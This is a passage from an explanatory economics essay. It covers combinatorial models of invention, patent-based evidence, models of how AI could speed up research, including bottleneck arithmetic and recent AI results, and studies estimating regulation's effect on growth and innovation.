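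Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl built that limit into a 2018 model. In the model, researchers get worse at searching as the set of possibilities grows, and progress slows but never stops. Agrawal and his coauthors doubt that AI could remove the limit permanently. The US Patent Office sorts inventions using more than 150,000 detailed categories, and the number of possible combinations of these categories has over 45,000 digits.

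Inventors might also stop using old technologies as parts of new ones. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, start with a model in which any two inventions can combine and the number of inventions becomes infinite at a finite date. If inventors quickly stop using old inventions, the number instead grows by a constant amount each year. If old inventions fade from use gradually, the number can still become infinite at a finite date, provided inventors combine enough inventions at a time.

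The evidence that old technologies quickly stop being useful in new inventions is weak. Charles Jones cites a 2013 study by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas, which found that new patents still draw on more than 80 percent of the technologies ever developed. Computer designers may have no use for steam engines, for example, but they still need screws.

### Large ideas or small ones

Patent counts can help to test Kortum's model against Charles Jones's. If only record-setting ideas earn a patent, Kortum's model implies a constant number of patents a year, because each one is a large percentage improvement. In Jones's model a typical new record is only slightly better than the old one, so steady growth requires more and more patents each year.

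Kortum's model fit the patent data when he wrote. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in 1915, in 1950 and in 1985. By 2019 the figure had reached 186,000, or 390,000 including foreign inventors. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model this rise in patents would have made the economy grow eight times as fast.

Changes in patent law could explain much of the increase in patents after 1980. Jones therefore looked at 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before most of the surge, and found that patents had increased in 121 of them. The breakthrough patents counted by Kelly and colleagues also rose about fourfold between 1900 and 1980, but were fairly flat from 1950 onward. The evidence favors small ideas, but it doesn't show the steady exponential rise that Jones's model predicts.

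### Two centuries of patents

In *Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015), Youn, Strumsky and colleagues looked for recombination in American patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new. One code, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvins in measuring and testing equipment. There are about 161,000 codes, grouped into 474 classes. Youn and colleagues treated each code as a technology and each patent's set of codes as a combination.

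"Invention as a combinatorial process" (Youn et al., 2015) reports that 77 percent of US patents granted from 1790 to 2010 carry at least two of the codes that the patent office uses to classify technologies. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one code, compared with about 12 percent now. Until about 1870, the number of codes grew as fast as the number of patents. After that, new codes became much rarer, while new combinations of codes kept pace with patents. About 60 of every 100 patents used a combination that no earlier patent had, and this ratio hardly changed in two centuries.

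This is the best evidence that inventors can keep inventing with few new technologies. It would also suggest that invention could continue even if fundamental discoveries in physics ended. But the Patent Office's record-keeping exaggerates the drop in new technology codes. When examiners create a code, they also apply it to every older patent that fits. A code created in the 1980s can therefore count as a nineteenth-century technology if a single nineteenth-century patent matches it.

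The steady 60 percent of patents with a new combination is also less impressive than it looks, because almost any random set drawn from 161,000 codes would be new. Youn and colleagues point out that inventors don't search at random, since the other 40 percent of patents reuse an earlier combination. Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas found that the share of patents with a new combination rose from 50 percent in the 1800s to more than 75 percent in recent decades. Both studies count against the idea that inventors are running out of combinations, but neither measures how valuable the combinations are.

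The 2014 draft of the same study bears more directly on the slowdown. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) called a combination narrow if all its codes came from one class, and broad if they came from several. About half of combinations were narrow before 1930, but only about 30 percent were in the decades after the Second World War. The share began to rise around 1970 and was back to about half by 2010.

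### Circuits built from circuits

Arthur and Polak simulated recombination on a computer, where they could watch every step. The computer started with one simple component, a logic gate called NAND, and a list of useful tasks, such as comparing or adding two numbers. At each step the computer wired together between 2 and 12 existing circuits at random. If the result did a listed task better or with fewer parts than any earlier circuit, the computer kept it as a new component.

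Within 250,000 steps, the computer produced circuits that could add two four-digit binary numbers. With a shorter list of tasks, all useful for addition, it built an eight-digit adder within 64,000 steps. There are more than 10^177,554 possible functions for a circuit of that size, so random wiring alone would practically never have found the adder. The computer built it by solving easier problems first and reusing the solutions.

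Progress depended heavily on those intermediate steps. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder, which adds two digits and a carry, from the shorter list of tasks, the computer failed to produce even a two-digit adder in a million steps, although every possible combination of NAND gates was still available. The process also failed to reach many goals when they replaced the useful tasks with random ones.

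The computer completed tasks in clusters, going for some time without completing any, then finding a key component and quickly completing several. Once it had a circuit for OR, for example, it soon found versions with three, four and five inputs. Most circuits were of little use as parts, but a few were used in a great many others, as transistors have been in real technology.

Unlike inventions in a real economy, the circuits in Arthur and Polak's experiment cost almost nothing to test, which removes the limit that Weitzman thought decisive. They also wrote the list of tasks themselves and chose ones that build neatly on one another. The experiment does show that recombination can produce long quiet periods even when the number of possibilities is enormous and growing.

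### The slow decades after 1970

Brynjolfsson and McAfee can accept almost everything Gordon says about the past, but they disagree with him about how using an invention affects later progress. Gordon thinks it mostly leaves fewer gains to make. On the recombination view, it also adds to the technologies that can be combined, so inventions in one field should keep making new ones possible in others.

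The two accounts therefore predict different effects from cheaper testing. If many good combinations remain undiscovered, anything that helps researchers find them should raise productivity growth across many industries. Gordon would expect more inventions but little extra growth, because he thinks the remaining gains are smaller.

The years after 1970 are evidence against the simplest version of the recombination view, in which having more technologies to combine means faster progress. Of all the patents the United States had issued by 2010, more than half came after 1980, so inventors had far more technologies to work with than in the 1950s. Productivity still grew more slowly, except during the decade of the computer boom.

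The slowdown in growth is weaker evidence against Weitzman's model. In that model, extra combinations make no difference once the capacity to test them limits growth, so a larger stock of existing technologies need not speed up growth. But growth should still have risen with the share of output spent on research. Charles Jones's model can fit slower growth if good combinations are rare enough. It then explains the period much as Bloom and colleagues do, and has the same difficulty explaining why growth slowed around 1970.

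Brynjolfsson argues that new combinations of technologies take years to raise productivity, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve. This delay explains short periods of slow productivity growth better than it explains the whole period since 1970.

The rise in narrow combinations is a better defense, because it suggests that recombination changed when growth did. Broad combinations were most common in the decades after the Second World War, when productivity grew quickly. They were less common before 1930 and after 1970, and in Gordon's figures growth was slower between 1890 and 1920 and after 1970. Joining distant technologies may open up new uses, whereas joining similar ones mostly refines what exists.

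But the match covers only three periods, so it could easily be a coincidence. A rush of patents within a few industries would also make narrow combinations more common, even if no one changed how they invent. And some narrow inventions are very important. The patent on recombinant DNA, the technique behind genetically engineered medicines, has 24 codes, 20 of them from a single class.

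## How far AI could speed up the search for ideas

If the capacity to test ideas limits growth, as Martin Weitzman thought, artificial intelligence could raise that limit in two ways. It could pick out the combinations most likely to work, so that researchers waste fewer tests. It could also do the research itself, so that the size of the research workforce no longer depends on population. Economists have modeled both, and the models in which machines replace researchers produce far more dramatic forecasts.

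### Testing the best candidates first

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, treat innovation as prediction followed by testing. Their example is the search for a small molecule that binds to a protein involved in a disease. With *N* parts to combine, chemists have 2ᴺ possible molecules to choose from. A predictive model, which may be a theory, a chemist's hunch or an AI system, gives each molecule a probability of success. The chemists rank the molecules by that probability and test from the top down until one works, or until the next one isn't worth the money. They run a test only if:

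probability of success × value of a success ≥ cost of the test

Suppose a success is worth $100 million and a test costs $5 million, so a molecule needs at least a 5 percent chance to be worth testing. Better predictions could then change the search as follows:

| Source of predictions | Chances of the top four molecules | Tests worth running | Chance of finding a drug | Average number of tests |
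|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists' judgment | 10%, 8%, 6%, 4% | 3 | 22% | 2.7 |
| AI | 40%, 20%, 4%, 2% | 2 | 52% | 1.6 |

The AI in this example more than doubles the chance of success while using fewer tests, although each test costs as much as before. In other cases better predictions make more molecules worth testing, so the laboratory needs more capacity. Agrawal and colleagues warn that much of the gain from AI could be lost without heavy investment in testing. They also see a case for running fast tests one after another instead of slow tests side by side, since researchers can then stop at the first success. Some laboratories are trying to automate the whole loop, with a robot testing what an AI proposes and the AI learning from the result. In 2023 Canada awarded one of the largest federal research grants in its history to such work.

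The gains from better prediction are limited, though. In the worked example of Weitzman's model, a million tests yield 10,000 new ideas. An AI that raised the success rate from 1 percent to 10 percent would yield 100,000 from the same tests, and a perfect one would yield a million. After that, only more or cheaper tests would help.

AI might also change which ideas inventors combine. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields. That would help if the rise in narrow combinations since 1970 has contributed to the slowdown. But in the model, AI also makes new inventions replace old ones faster, so an ambitious combination has less time to earn back its cost.

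Testing is only one stage of research. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide the work into four stages and multiply their productivities together:

research productivity = asking questions × finding ideas × designing candidates × testing them

AI has arguably helped most with design. The main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AI can also suggest questions. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan started from the finding that a defendant's appearance strongly predicts whether an American judge will order detention before trial. Their algorithm altered mug shots to raise the predicted chance of release. People who compared the pairs of photos noticed that the altered faces were better groomed and fuller, and few researchers would have thought to study how full a defendant's face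 is.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgment will remain essential for perhaps ten years, especially where data are scarce. But multiplying the productivities of the research stages is an optimistic way to estimate AI's effect, because a tenfold gain in design then makes research ten times as productive even if testing hasn't improved. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about whether research works this way.

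### Machines in place of researchers

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones consider what happens if AI produces ideas itself. New ideas raise output, higher output pays for more machines, and the machines produce more ideas. In the extreme case, this loop leads to a "singularity", in which growth accelerates until income becomes infinite at a finite date.

The loop also has to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Charles Jones's estimate for the American economy implies that research must increase eightfold each time the stock of ideas doubles to keep growth steady. If doubling the stock roughly doubles output, the economy can afford only about twice as many machines, so each dollar spent on machines must buy about four times as much research.

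If AI keeps improving at its current pace, it looks able to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient every year, whereas American total factor productivity takes decades to double. If this continued and AI could do all the work of research, the supply of machine research would grow much faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and economic growth would accelerate.

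In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) think AI may not need to do all research for growth to become explosive. In their model, advances in one field of research help other fields, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. A simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, in which machines do all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, reached a singularity within six years.

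Growth shows no sign of such an explosion yet. *The Third Great Transition* (Galor 2026) offers a theory of why it might come without warning. In its model, AI keeps improving, but each advance contributes less as the technological frontier moves on, so productivity growth stays steady. Once AI passes a threshold of ability, it can innovate without people, and growth either settles at a much higher rate or accelerates indefinitely. Productivity statistics can't show whether the theory is right, because they would look the same in a world approaching the threshold as in a world without one. The abilities of AI systems are a better guide.

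### Why the slowest steps set the pace

Suppose AI makes 80 percent of a research project's work instantaneous but leaves the other 20 percent unchanged. A project that took ten months now takes two, so research goes five times faster. It can't go any faster than that, however intelligent the AI becomes. More generally:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work unchanged + share done by AI ÷ how many times faster AI does it)

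If AI did its 80 percent ten times faster instead of instantly, the speed-up would be 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Making the AI infinitely faster from there only raises the speed-up to 5, whereas giving it more of the work can raise the maximum a great deal:

| Share of research that becomes instant | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

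AI can raise the limit on how fast research goes by reducing the amount of slow work. Suppose laboratory testing is the 20 percent of research time that AI can't speed up. If better predictions halve the number of tests, testing takes only 10 percent of the original time, and research can go up to ten times faster.

In Charles Jones's model, a one-time fivefold speed-up in research would raise TFP growth from 1 percent a year to 5 percent, but growth would then fall back as ideas became harder to find. The stock of ideas would end up about 70 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, because the long-run gain in the model is the cube root of the speed-up, and the cube root of 5 is 1.71. Growth would stay high only if AI kept speeding up research.

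Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They call the tasks that hold back production "weak links". How much these tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here describes how easily plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy's costs, output would rise to:

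new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. If σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another, is 0.5, infinitely productive software writing would raise output by only about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in half of the country's paid work, their stand-in for all cognitive work, would raise output by less than 20 percent. If people always had to do 5 percent of tasks, perfect automation of the rest would make output about 3.6 times as large, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

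To support their model, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of TFP growth since then would have been lost, even if existing machines had improved as fast as they did. They used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks businesses had automated, a method they call "heroic". They also estimate that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but that lower bound falls to 0.1 points if the tool overstated automation by a factor of two. The historical numbers are therefore fragile, though the weak-link argument doesn't depend on them.

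The model also allows for explosive growth, with income becoming infinite around 2060, if AI makes the whole economy improve like the computer industry. This happens only once machines can do every task. If AI instead continues past patterns of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives a rule that a small percentage improvement in AI speeds up research by that percentage times the machines' share of the research budget. If a laboratory spends 20 percent of its budget on machines, a 10 percent better AI speeds up its work by about 2 percent. As AI improves, the laboratory needs to spend less of its budget on the work AI does, so each further improvement speeds up research less unless AI also takes over new tasks.

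Models without weak links give very different results. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the growth rate and automating 13 percent is enough to make growth explosive. The model assumes that abundant machine work can always make up for scarce human work. Davidson and colleagues argue that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. This is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, so the two sides disagree mainly about how soon machines will be able to do the last, hardest tasks.

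### What AI had done by late 2026

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu left AI-driven science out of his forecast of AI's effect on growth, because he thought large advances of that sort unlikely within ten years. In mathematics they took about two. Carollo and colleagues give as an example the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI resolved in 2026. It concerns whether the equations for the flow of fluids always have well-behaved solutions, and it was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

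These problems have been solved, but no product needed the solutions. Engineers had used the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft for decades without knowing the answer. The proofs may still matter for technology if their methods turn out to be useful elsewhere, but finding that out usually takes years.

The new result on matrix multiplication is closer to an invention, because it includes a method. Computers constantly multiply large grids of numbers, including to run AI. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps for two *n*-by-*n* grids, and decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 2.25 in October, then proved in November that no method can have a lower exponent.

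The method may not speed up real computers. The exponent describes what happens as the grids grow without limit, and earlier record-breaking methods had such large overheads that nobody used them. The November proof also shows that the exponent can't fall any further, much as Carnot's law limits the efficiency of heat engines. Programmers may still find faster ways to multiply grids of ordinary size.

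Proteins are closer to a product. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins to bind to five chosen targets. Specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, and laboratory tests found signs of binding for all five targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*. At that rate, a laboratory would need to test about nine designs per success on average. Testing 20 would give it roughly a 90 percent chance of at least one success, if the designs succeed or fail independently.

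A success rate that high makes testing far more productive, as Agrawal and colleagues' model predicts. But a protein that binds to its target is an early-stage invention. To become a drug, it must also be safe, reach the right part of the body and help patients in clinical trials. If finding a candidate took four years and the trials another six, an instant search would cut the total from ten years to six.

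Economists who forecast AI's effects mostly ask how much more it will let people produce. The economist Diane Coyle argues in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that they should also ask what the extra output is for, since growth comes from meeting people's needs. By that test, the protein designs matter more than the proofs, though the proofs are the greater intellectual feat.

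### Errors, crowding and understanding

Someone also has to check what AI produces, which Carl Benedikt Frey calls a "verification tax". AI's mistakes can look convincing, so an expert has to check its work, and that can take as much time as the AI saved. In 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion with invented citations, which the opposing lawyers caught. Frey also cites a trial in which experienced programmers took about 19 percent longer when they used AI. The trial tested tools from early 2025, and AI has become far better at programming since then, so the result is a poor guide to the size of the tax now.

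Frey's argument implies that the tax varies widely between fields. It is low where checking is easy, which helps explain why AI's most striking results have come in mathematics. A computer program can check a formal proof line by line, as the proof-checking language Lean did for the matrix exponent, but no program can confirm that a drug works in people or that a new battery lasts ten years. Charles Jones adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people must still decide which hypothesis is worth testing.

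AI may also draw researchers toward the same subjects. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, among about 41 million. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics studied shrank by almost 5 percent. Part of the difference in output may exist because successful scientists adopt new tools sooner. The narrowing is modest, and it is to be expected from a tool that works best where data are plentiful. Agrawal and colleagues' model suggests running some tests that will probably fail, to collect data where there are few. An individual scientist has little reason to run such tests, however, because much of the benefit goes to others.

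In September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, raised a different objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but thought that companies were harming the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that solving a problem is only a stand-in for the real goal of understanding.

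Their objection matters for innovation if new technologies come from combining old ones. Mathematicians can reuse a method they learn from a proof, but a proof that nobody can follow gives them little beyond the answer. People can still use a technology long before they understand it well. Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines more than a century before Carnot worked out the limit on their efficiency. Once engineers had his theory, they could design engines from it, as Rudolf Diesel set out to do in the 1890s.

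## How regulation could slow innovation

Regulation can keep a working, funded invention off the market by forbidding it or by making approval too slow and expensive. Peter Thiel blames much of the slowdown on this. He argues that software kept advancing because it needed little permission, while rules and political opposition held back energy, transport and medicine. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation* describes this as a social theory, in which societies chose safety over breakthroughs they could have had. If this theory is right, governments could speed up innovation by changing their laws, whereas they couldn't change a physical limit such as Carnot's limit on engine efficiency. The R Street Institute's *Peter Thiel, Rachel Carson, and Regulatory Double Standards* observes that Thiel offers no program for doing this.

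Thiel's 2011 essay, *The End of the Future*, dates the turn away from progress to the summer of 1969, when the Woodstock festival followed the first moon landing by a few weeks. But Thiel also complains that government now does too little. He credits the state with the moon landings and with building the atomic bomb in about three years. Deregulation alone wouldn't bring back projects like these. He doubts that any American politician would cut health spending to pay for biotechnology research.

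Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Promethean Backlash* (2022) quotes a writer who sees no modern precedent for rich democracies giving up moon landings, supersonic airliners and the building of nuclear plants. The closest parallel he finds is Ming China, which abandoned its treasure fleet in the fifteenth century. Cost is a simpler explanation for at least the end of the moon landings, since only governments were paying for them.

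### Energy use since the 1970s

J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who has written widely on nanotechnology, argued in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* that the great change of the 1970s was in energy. He started from the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed that the world's coal output had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. In *From Where is my Flying Car, chapter 3* (2021), Hall estimates that the useful energy available to civilization grew by about 7 percent a year for some three centuries:

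7% more useful energy ≈ 3% more people + 2% better efficiency + 2% more energy per person

He calls this trend the Henry Adams curve. American energy use per person followed the 2 percent path until the 1970s and then stopped growing. Another fifty years at 2 percent would have raised it about 2.7-fold. *Growth and regulation* (Cochrane 2020) quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who endorsed Hall's thesis on his blog, as writing that each American would now be using about 30 times as much energy. That would take fifty years of growth at 7 percent, a rate that wrongly counts population growth and better efficiency as growth in energy use per person.

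Hall also checked predictions that futurists and science fiction writers made in the 1950s and 1960s. Most of the failed forecasts were for technologies that needed plentiful energy, such as flying cars. He blames regulation, especially of nuclear power, and in a summary for the Next Big Idea Club he says that flying cars face no technological or economic obstacle.

Energy use per person did flatten, but regulation may not have been the cause. Oil prices jumped in 1973 and again in 1979, and expensive oil would have stopped the same energy-hungry machines. Some uses of energy, such as home heating, had also reached a natural limit. And American output per person roughly doubled between 1977 and 2007 while energy use per person stayed flat, so growth was possible without using more energy per person.

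Some readers suggested to Hall that computing had replaced energy. He answered that efficiency was always part of the curve, and that the biggest relative gains came in the eighteenth century, when James Watt's steam engine replaced Newcomen's. A computer running on two small batteries can now do 10,000 times the work of a 1970 machine that drew a kilowatt. But people want computation only for what it does for them, and Hall thinks it has done little for waitresses and truck drivers. This is a fair answer about computers, but it doesn't settle whether regulation, oil prices or saturation flattened the curve.

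### How rules reach inventors

Waiting for approval can make a project unprofitable even if it doesn't raise the project's cost. Suppose a product costs $100 million to develop and will bring in $200 million when it goes on sale. If investors want a return of 8 percent a year, that income is worth $136 million today if it arrives in five years, so the project is worth doing. If approval takes another five years, the income is worth only $93 million today, which is less than the development cost, so investors won't fund the project.

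Approval also costs money, and much of that cost is the same however many units a company sells. A $10 million approval comes to $10 per unit if the company sells a million units, and $1,000 if it sells ten thousand. The first Trump White House, which was arguing for deregulation, estimated that complying with regulations cost small firms $11,724 per employee and firms with more than 100 workers $9,083. Rules that burden small firms more could therefore add to the decline in competition that Égert blames for part of the slowdown.

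Liability applies after a product is sold. A company that might have to pay for harm its product causes can estimate the cost for an old design from past accidents, but a new design has no such record. The new design can therefore look like the riskier investment even when it is safer to use.

Building something large usually requires the consent of many bodies, and each can block it. If ten bodies decide independently and each approves 90 percent of projects, only about 35 percent of projects go ahead. The economist Mancur Olson thought that interest groups slowly accumulate in any stable society and that rules accumulate with them. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, compare such rules to pebbles in a stream, since each might pass a cost-benefit test but enough of them together will dam the water.

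Finally, talented people may leave heavily regulated fields. Thiel wrote that nobody could in good conscience encourage a student in 2011 to take up nuclear engineering. The loss would outlast the rules, because a country that relaxed them would have few trained engineers left. It would also be hard to see in national figures, since a talented person who moves into software still counts as doing research.

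All of these mechanisms should slow heavily regulated industries more than others, but two findings don't fit this well. Fernald found that the slowdown after 2004 was greatest in industries that made or used a lot of information technology, which include some of the least regulated. Research productivity also fell 18-fold in computer chips, which don't need regulatory approval before sale. Regulation may have made progress harder in some fields, but it can't be the general reason why new ideas have become harder to find.

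### Counting pages

Several economists have tried to estimate how much regulation reduces output across the economy. Dawson and Seater (2008), in *Federal Regulation and Aggregate Economic Growth*, measured regulation by the number of pages in the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains every American federal rule in force. The count rose from 19,335 in 1949 to 134,261 in 2005. They fitted an equation in which regulation and tax rates could change both the level and the trend of output, then calculated how output would have grown if the code had stayed at its 1949 length. In this version of the paper, they estimated that added regulation cut growth by about one percentage point a year, which left output in 2005 at 56 percent of what it would otherwise have been.

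Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto used a more refined measure in *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (2020). A database called RegData counts words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in the federal code, and a machine-learning program estimates which industries each passage affects. This lets researchers compare industries whose rules grew at different speeds. Dawson (2020), in *Regulation and Productivity Growth*, sets their result beside his own:

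| Estimate | Measure of regulation | Period | Growth lost, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawson and Seater, 2008 draft | Pages | 1949–2005 | About 1 |
| Dawson and Seater, published in 2013 | Pages | 1949–2005 | About 2 |
| Dawson's update | Pages | 1949–2016 | 1.4 |
| Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto | Restrictive words | 1977–2012 | 0.8 |

Even the smallest estimate, a loss of 0.8 percentage points of growth a year, would leave output about a quarter smaller after 35 years. The America First Policy Institute (2025) has used this estimate to forecast how deregulation would affect the federal budget. The published estimate by Dawson and Seater (2013) is hard to believe. Two extra percentage points of growth a year for 56 years would have made American output three times as large in 2005. Since output usually grows by about 3 percent a year, the economy would have had to grow as fast as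 it did in the late-1990s boom for more than half a century.

The page-count estimates are also unstable. The published equation for TFP had 23 parameters to fit 57 yearly observations, which makes it easy to mistake noise for a pattern. When Dawson added the eleven years to 2016, the estimated loss of TFP growth fell from 1.95 points a year to 1. The drag from regulation, which had eased during the 1970s slowdown in the original estimates, now grew during it. Dawson takes this as stronger evidence that regulation caused the slowdown, and he is right that the longer record and simpler equation reduce the risk of error. But a result that changes so much with eleven more observations could easily change again.

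The number of pages of regulation is a poor measure of how much rules restrict anyone. An index from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, shows regulation in seven industries falling by 66 percent between 1978 and 1998, when the United States freed its airlines, railroads and trucking firms to compete. Over the same years, the federal rules on highways, shipping and transportation shrank by less than 2 percent, from 8,400 pages to 8,261. This suggests that page counts change little even after a major deregulation, though Dawson and Seater cite the fall as a sign that the two measures move together. They are more convincing when they point out that the index leaves out environmental and safety rules. The federal code as a whole grew by 47 percent over the same period.

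The direction of causation is also uncertain. According to the Niskanen Center, people in many countries care more about their surroundings as they become secure, and environmental conditions begin to improve once income reaches roughly $10,000 a head. Countries may therefore add rules because they have become rich, and their growth might slow at that stage for other reasons. Dawson found that changes in TFP didn't predict later changes in regulation. That test can detect a response within a few years, but it would probably miss rules that build up over decades of rising wealth. Goldschlag and Tabarrok add that data from a single country can show causation only under strong assumptions. The effects of anything else that changed around 1970 could be mistaken for the effects of regulation.

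The estimated effect of regulation depends heavily on how regulation is measured. According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Federal Regulations Impede Economic Growth?* (2013), Tara Sinclair and Kathryn Vesey used the budgets of federal regulatory agencies instead of page counts and found no effect on American growth or jobs. Budgets are no better than page counts as a measure of how strict the rules are.

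*Regulation and Economic Growth* (Coffey and McLaughlin, 2022) studies British Columbia, which introduced a "regulatory budget" in 2001 to limit its rules. It estimates that the province's growth rate rose by about 25 percent relative to other Canadian provinces, which would take growth of 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent. This is better evidence than a page count of regulations, because the other provinces show what might have happened without the change. But British Columbia might have recovered anyway after a decade of poor growth, and its new government also cut income taxes sharply in 2001.

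### French firms with 49 workers

The most convincing evidence that rules can reduce innovation comes from French labor regulations that take effect when a company reaches 50 employees. The company must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Firms with 49 and 51 workers are otherwise similar. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) followed 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007 to measure how the threshold affected their patenting.

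Larger firms are more likely to patent. In France, the share of firms that patent rises almost in a straight line with size until just below 50 workers, where it drops sharply. Aghion and colleagues call this dip an "innovation valley". They argue that firms just below the threshold have less reason to innovate, because a successful new product would make them grow past 49 workers and face new regulatory costs.

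Firms near the threshold could differ in other ways, so the researchers also used changes in foreign demand that no French firm controlled. For example, a company already selling cars to China in 2000 gained when Chinese demand boomed. A 10 percent larger market led to about 1.1 percent more patents on average, but firms with 45 to 49 workers responded much less than others. This is strong evidence that the rules discouraged them from innovating.

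To estimate the effect on the whole country, Aghion and colleagues treated the rules as a tax on profits. Above the threshold, patents rise with size only 94.9 percent as steeply as below it. Their model links this ratio to the tax:

ratio of slopes = (1 − tax)^(1 ÷ (η − 1))

η measures how quickly the returns to extra research spending diminish. They set it at 1.5, based on earlier research on firms of similar size, which makes the exponent 2. The tax is then 1 minus the square root of 0.949, or about 2.6 percent. In the model, such a tax reduces innovation by 5.7 percent and lowers French growth from about 1.7 percent a year to 1.6 percent.

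The national figure is much less certain than the dip. The slope for larger firms is 5 percent flatter, but the statistical uncertainty (standard error) in the small-firm slope alone is about 6 percent of that slope. Other methods gave a tax of between 1 and 5 percent. In favor of the estimate, Aghion and colleagues found no such flattening in the United States or Britain, which add fewer labor rules at 50 workers.

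A loss of a tenth of a point is far below the American estimates, although it covers only one group of labor rules. Ten such groups would take a full point off growth if each reduced growth by the same amount and their effects added up, but nobody has shown that both conditions hold.

The French rules reduced the number of incremental patents, but not the number of patents that later inventors cited heavily or whose wording was most novel. Aghion and colleagues reason that a firm willing to cross the threshold wants an invention big enough to make it worthwhile. So if the slowdown came from a shortage of great inventions, as Gordon thinks, rules like these would explain little of it. They would matter more if growth comes mostly from small improvements, as in Charles Jones's model of recombination.

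Studies of other labor laws have found mixed effects on innovation. Rachel Griffith and Gareth Macartney compared the patents of multinational companies across countries and found that strong job protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation, the reverse of the French pattern. Viral Acharya and coauthors found that laws against unfair dismissal in American states increased innovation, perhaps because employees took more risks when they were harder to fire. In Spain, innovation rose after the government relaxed a rule that applied above a certain firm size, which agrees with the French finding that such rules reduce innovation overall.

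### Regulation and new businesses

The growth of regulation might explain why Americans start fewer businesses, if rules keep newcomers out. New establishments fell from 13.7 percent of all establishments in 1980 to 11.7 percent just before the Great Recession. Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University who was no defender of regulation, tested with Goldschlag whether regulation caused the decline. They used RegData to compare 75 industries from 1999 to 2013, checking whether startups, job creation and job destruction fell in each industry as its federal rules increased.

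Researchers found no significant link between regulation and the decline in new business and job turnover, even when they allowed up to two years for rules to take effect. Waste management faces more than ten times as much regulation as courier services, yet new business and job turnover declined widely across both heavily and lightly regulated industries. Regulation in the average industry grew by about 3 percent a year. Even at the unfavorable end of the margin of error, this growth would have lowered the startup rate by only about 0.6 percentage points over the fourteen years studied, compared with a long-run decline of about one point every fourteen years.

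The comparison removes anything that affected all industries in the same year, so it would miss the effect of a general increase in regulation. It also covers only federal rules, although states and cities decide much of what people may build. Other research on American industries does link regulation to fewer new firms, especially small ones. Business turnover is different from innovation, since most new businesses invent nothing. Goldschlag and Tabarrok acknowledge that a rule could shrink an industry without changing how quickly firms enter and leave it. Their result is good evidence against one way regulation could slow growth, but it can't rule out harm from the delays and vetoes that worry Thiel and Hall.

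### What rules can give back

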